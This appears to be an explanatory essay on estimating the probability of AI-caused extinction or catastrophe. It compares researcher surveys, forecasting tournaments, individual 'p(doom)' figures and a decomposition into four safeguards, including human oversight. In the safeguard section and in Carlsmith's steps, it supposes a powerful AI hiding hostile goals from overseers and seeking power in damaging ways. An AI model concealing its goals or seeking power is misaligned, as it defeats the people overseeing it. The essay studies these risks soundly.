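How much a company should spend on protecting a model depends partly on how likely the worst outcome is. Insurers can estimate the risk of ordinary cybercrime from experience, because attacks happen every day, victims make claims, and an insurer that charges too little soon loses money. They can calculate an average loss, although a few enormous losses can make it misleading. The FBI reported almost $21 billion in losses from cybercrime in 2025, more than double the 2022 figure, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*. The median expert in the institute's survey expects $46 billion in 2031 if AI progresses slowly and $70 billion if it progresses rapidly. Anyone will be able to check these forecasts against the losses reported for 2031.

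Extinction by AI has never happened, so there are no past cases from which to estimate its probability. The blogger titotal argues in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* that counting the deaths AI has caused so far would not help much, because there are too few to show a trend, and any trend would describe today's systems rather than the future ones that people worry about.

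Scientists can sometimes estimate the risk of something that has never happened to humanity. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, give the example of asteroids. Astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts, and because impacts become rarer with size in a predictable way, they can estimate how often to expect a catastrophic one. Nobody knows of a similar rule for estimating the probability of extinction from the frequency of small AI failures, because the outcome depends on future inventions and on how governments respond.

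Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, describes the difference as randomness versus ignorance. If a die has three visible sides, one with a star and two blank, and three hidden sides, then at least one of the six sides has a star, and as many as four might. Someone who assumes that the hidden sides resemble the visible ones would put the chance of rolling a star at one in three. Lohn thinks cyber intrusions are common enough for statistics to be useful, but that with existential risk from AI, most of the sides are still hidden.

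### Asking the experts

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports on an autumn 2023 survey of 2,778 people who had published at six leading venues, the largest survey of AI researchers up to that time. Most respondents answered one of three versions of a question about extinction. The most common version asked for the probability of "future AI advances causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". Another asked about the same outcome arising from "human inability to control future advanced AI systems", and a third set a limit of 100 years.

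In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute took a different approach, with a tournament in which 169 people spent months writing forecasts and trying to persuade each other. Some were experts on AI or on other risks. Others were "superforecasters", who have excellent records on shorter-term questions, mostly about politics and economics. According to Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, the question was whether AI would "cause human extinction or reduce the global population below 5,000".

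The institute now also runs a regular panel, which Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) describe in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*. Narayanan co-wrote the report, which is consistent with his view that forecasting is useful for AI milestones but not for extinction. The panel began with 339 experts from industry, universities and elsewhere. In May and June 2026, the institute asked the panel about an AI catastrophe that kills more than 10 per cent of humanity (about 800 million people) within five years, so the question is about global catastrophe, not extinction.

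| Source | Who answered | Outcome | Median estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grace and colleagues, 2023 | 1,321 AI researchers | AI causes extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment | 5% |
| Grace and colleagues, 2023 | 661 AI researchers | The same, because people cannot control AI | 10% |
| Grace and colleagues, 2023 | 655 AI researchers | AI causes extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment within 100 years | 5% |
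| Tournament, 2022 | 88 superforecasters | AI leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive by 2100 | 0.38% |
| Tournament, 2022 | 29 AI experts | AI leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive by 2100 | 3% |
| Expert panel, 2026 | AI experts | AI kills over 10% of humanity by 2100 | 2% if AI progress is slow, 10% if rapid |

Answers to the survey varied widely, which the medians don't show. For the most common version of the question, the mean was 16.2 per cent, more than three times the median, because a minority of respondents gave very high figures.

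Two of the survey results are also inconsistent. Researchers asked about extinction or disempowerment caused by losing control of AI gave a median probability of 10 per cent, while those asked about AI causing either outcome in any way gave 5 per cent. Loss of control is only one of those ways, so it can't be more likely than all of them combined. Each researcher saw only one version of the question, so nobody contradicted themselves. The first group's estimate was perhaps higher because naming a particular danger makes it easier to imagine.

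Even assuming rapid AI progress, the 2026 panel's estimate is slightly lower than the 12 per cent chance that the tournament's AI experts gave the same 10 per cent catastrophe in 2022. The newer estimate therefore doesn't suggest growing alarm, but the two groups were different people, so we can't tell whether experts have become less worried.

More discussion has not brought the two sides together. The Forecasting Research Institute later recruited 22 people who disagreed about AI to examine their disagreement together. The concerned group, all experts in relevant fields, predicted a 20 per cent chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, while the sceptics, mostly superforecasters, predicted 0.12 per cent.

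### Individual estimates

Many people first heard such numbers in September 2026, when the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a public warning. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) describes an "online panic" as millions discovered that AI researchers routinely discuss the odds of human extinction. That month, Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, personally estimated a more than 10 per cent chance of extinction within a decade, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter. Hubinger considered current models low-risk.

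In November, Paul Christiano told an audience in Toronto that there was "a high risk of an AI takeover" within three years, Forbes Australia reported. The statement contains no percentage, and an AI takeover would not necessarily kill everyone. Still, three years is very soon, and in 2022 Christiano was among those who argued that Yudkowsky was too pessimistic about learning from experiments.

Some individual estimates are much higher. Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, cites an estimate of about 50 per cent, with no date attached, from Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The paper also cites a reported 70 per cent within three years from Marcus Williams of OpenAI, assuming no regulation or coordinated slowdown. If Williams thought such measures had an even chance of happening and would remove the danger completely, the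 overall estimate would be 35 per cent. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports estimates ranging from effectively zero, from Yann LeCun, to 99 per cent, from Yampolskiy.

These are all individual judgements. They show that some people who know the technology well are very worried, but nobody chose these people as a representative sample, and alarming estimates are more likely to make the news than reassuring ones.

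### The effects of wording and selection

The term "p(doom)" usually means someone's best guess at the probability of an AI catastrophe, but people disagree about what counts as "doom" or "catastrophe". In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts judged in late 2025 that 18 of 24 kinds of risk each had more than a 10 per cent chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 if people carried on as usual, such as more than a million deaths or a financial loss of more than $100 billion. The median member of the Forecasting Research Institute's panel put the chance of a catastrophe by 2030 at between 0.08 and 1 per cent, but there the word meant the death of more than a tenth of humanity.

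The panel's answers vary just as much. Its median expert saw a 62 per cent chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage before the end of 2050. The median estimate for a catastrophe that kills over 10 per cent of humanity by 2050 was 1 per cent if AI progress is slow and 5 per cent if it is rapid.

People are also unsure how to express very small probabilities. Grace and colleagues cite an experiment in which college graduates estimated existential risk from AI. Those who had first seen the odds of some other unlikely events gave much lower estimates, and answers differed by a factor of almost a million depending on how the question was asked. AI researchers may be less suggestible because they work with numbers, but they expected machines to be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047 and every occupation only by 2116,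 even though the two milestones are similar.

The estimates also depend on who answers. At a public event about AI risk at Harvard, the audience's median answer to a slightly altered version of the 2023 extinction question was around 50 per cent, ten times the researchers' figure. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) attributes much of the gap to the audience having chosen to attend.

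Researchers also select themselves, and only 15 per cent of those Grace's team contacted took the survey. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that people often enter AI because they believe it will change the world, and that anyone who believes this may reasonably fear it too. But selection could also work the other way. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that surveys may include too many researchers who are optimistic about their field's potential. *Why do Experts Disagree* found that many AI experts knew little about the main ideas in AI safety. In the 2023 survey, people who had thought more about AI risk tended to give higher estimates, but we can't tell whether thinking about the risk made them worried or the reverse.

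### Does a good forecasting record help?

It might make sense to trust extinction estimates more when they come from better forecasters. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), the writer Benjamin Todd compared 18 months of AI forecasts with what had happened. He found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts had also underestimated it, but by less, and company leaders had slightly overestimated it.

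Some of the errors were very large. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median prediction was that AI would solve a major open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, in about 2054. AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, and by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems. Todd expected AI to score 32 per cent on FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, by the end of 2026, but it reached 94 per cent by September.

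An extinction forecast combines a guess about when very powerful AI will arrive with a guess about what will happen afterwards. Todd's results bear on the first guess, and are a good reason to distrust a low extinction estimate that depends on AI progressing slowly. In a follow-up survey, the tournament's organisers asked participants to assume that artificial general intelligence would arrive by 2070. The superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225 to 1 per cent, and the AI experts' from 2 to 6 per cent. This suggests that correcting for slow timelines would raise the superforecasters' estimate several times over, but still leave it far below Irving's and Williams's.

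Todd's comparison covers test scores, revenue and the use of AI at work, so it doesn't test the second guess, about whether a powerful system would turn on people and whether they could stop it. Most forecasters correctly predicted that AI would not yet have large effects on economic output or employment, so someone who underestimates its capabilities may still be right about how slowly AI changes the world.

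Even a perfect record on ordinary questions might not show that a forecaster can estimate very small risks. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who always know the true probability, but the second never gives a figure below 1 per cent. The second would overstate a one-in-a-million risk by a factor of 10,000, but the two would agree on almost every other question. Under a common scoring rule, it would take about 100 million forecasts to be reasonably sure which was better.

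This example is about distinguishing a probability of 1 per cent from one in a million. A forecaster who regularly said 50 per cent when the true probability was 3 per cent would look bad after a few dozen similar events, but for extinction there are no such events to score. The tournament's organisers therefore rewarded people for predicting each other's answers. Those who did this best gave lower extinction estimates, but Hadshar points out that the superforecasters are a small community whose members often discuss forecasts, so they may simply know each other's opinions.

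AI forecasting may not settle the probabilities either. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that AI systems now equal or beat the best human forecasters on traditional questions. Researchers still need to find out how quickly the systems' performance declines on less traditional ones.

### Four safeguards that would all have to fail

Another approach is to split the question into smaller ones. Two of the philosophers who wrote about the doomed climber have tried this with a third colleague. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2026), in *AI Survival Stories*, describe four ways in which humanity might survive:

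- Technical plateau: scientific barriers prevent AI from ever becoming extremely powerful.
- Cultural plateau: humanity bans the research that would make it so.
- Alignment: AI becomes extremely powerful, but its goals keep it from destroying humanity.
- Oversight: people reliably detect and disable any system that does have destructive goals.

If these are the only ways to survive, AI destroys humanity only if all four fail. The probability of that is

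P(doom) = P(no technical plateau) × P(no ban, given no technical plateau) × P(alignment fails, given neither plateau) × P(oversight fails, given that the other three have failed)

| Chance that each safeguard fails | Chance that all four fail |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.01% |
| 32% | 1% |
| 50% | 6% |
| 90% | 66% |

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne argue that an optimist would need unreasonable confidence to rule out a significant risk. Someone who is 50 per cent confident in each of four safeguards is left with a 6 per cent chance of doom. Lowering that to 1 per cent requires about 68 per cent confidence in each safeguard, which doesn't seem unreasonable. Lowering it to one in 10,000 requires 90 per cent confidence in each.

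As with the yearly risks, each probability takes the earlier failures into account, which is easy to forget when choosing the numbers. Suppose oversight fails half the time overall but 90 per cent of the time when the other three safeguards have failed, perhaps because a powerful system with hostile goals is good at hiding them. If the first three each have a 50 per cent chance of failing, the chance that all four fail is 11 per cent, instead of the 6 per cent you would get by using oversight's overall failure rate.

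Each result also depends on what a person assumes. The 6 per cent figure includes the chance that extremely powerful AI never exists. If someone is sure that neither scientific obstacles nor a ban will prevent it, only alignment and oversight could still avert doom. If each has a 50 per cent chance of failing, the chance of doom is 25 per cent.

These results aren't directly comparable with the surveys, because Cappelen and colleagues consider a period of a few thousand years. They count extinction, a drastic and lasting fall in population, and a loss of people's ability to make meaningful choices as doom. They exclude a future in which AI governs humanity but leaves people a good deal of freedom in their personal lives, although that could still be permanent disempowerment.

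The list of safeguards may also be incomplete. For example, many AI systems of similar strength might hold each other in check, even if some had bad goals and people could not supervise them. If this fifth safeguard had a 50 per cent chance of working after the others had failed, the 6 per cent estimate would fall to 3 per cent.

Joseph Carlsmith's earlier estimate used similar arithmetic but listed the steps to disaster. Carlsmith gave a 65 per cent chance that sufficiently capable systems would be possible and affordable by 2070, then 80 per cent that people would have strong incentives to build them, 40 per cent that safe ones would be much harder to build than dangerous ones that look attractive, and 65 per cent that some would seek power in ways that did enormous damage. Multiplying these gives about 14 per cent, and further steps reduced the chance of an existential catastrophe to 5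 per cent. Carlsmith's method differs from that of *AI Survival Stories* mainly in that readers have to say how likely each step towards disaster is, rather than what would prevent disaster.

Splitting the question into parts makes it easier to see where two people disagree, but it doesn't provide evidence for the individual probabilities, and errors in them multiply.

### Eighty million expected deaths

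A small probability can matter a great deal if the loss is large enough. Decision-makers often multiply the probability by the loss to get an expected loss. A 1 per cent chance of killing eight billion people gives 80 million expected deaths. The superforecasters' 0.38 per cent would give about 30 million, and the tournament experts' 3 per cent would give 240 million.

In this example, the 80 million deaths are an average of two outcomes, a 99 per cent chance that nobody dies and a 1 per cent chance that everyone does. Nobody is predicting that 80 million people will die. An insurer can plan on paying about its expected loss, because it has many customers and their good and bad luck roughly cancel out. Humanity has only one planet, so it can't average out its risk in this way.

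The calculation also ignores whether anyone recovers. A 10 per cent chance of killing 800 million people also gives 80 million expected deaths, but more than seven billion people would survive. Treating extinction as worse requires counting something besides the immediate deaths, such as the people who would otherwise have lived in the future.

Narayanan and Kapoor think the reasoning becomes dangerous when the loss of all future generations is treated as almost infinitely bad, because even a tiny chance of extinction then outweighs everything else. They compare this to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because even a small chance of eternal hell is too much to risk. Even if only people alive today are counted, a 1 per cent guess could still seem to justify stopping AI development altogether. They argue that governments should not limit people's freedom based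 on a number that nobody can justify to the people affected. They prefer policies that do some good even if the risk turns out to be negligible.

One reply is that a government that refuses to estimate the risk still acts on an implicit estimate. Suppose a safety measure costs as much as saving 80,000 lives by other means, and extinction would kill eight billion people. The measure is worth its cost if it lowers the chance of extinction by more than one in 100,000. A government that rejects it as too expensive is acting as though the reduction is smaller than that.

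A reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay questions their confidence that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk, since it is hard to see how they can know this if nobody can estimate the risk. The reader agrees that policies should do some good if the risk is small, and adds that they should also do some good if it is large. Narayanan and Kapoor say little about why forecasts might be too low, because they think the burden of proof lies with those who want restrictions. That is a reasonable principle about the use of government power, but it isn't evidence that the risk is small.

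Another reader argues, against both sides, that p(doom) doesn't measure how much a policy would change the risk, which a government needs to know when choosing one. With climate change, a government can compare a policy with a future in which nobody tries to cut emissions. AI has no such baseline, because companies already work on making their systems controllable in order to sell them.

Lohn suggests that officials ask experts how strong the evidence for a catastrophe is and, separately, how strong the evidence against it is. Two experts might both put the probability at 25 per cent because a quarter of their evidence points to catastrophe and three-quarters points away, even though one has strong evidence on both sides and the other has almost none. A government that heard only "25 per cent" would treat the two estimates alike. Lohn's questions would show it that the second expert could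 easily change their mind, and that more research might be worth paying for before making a decision that is hard to reverse.
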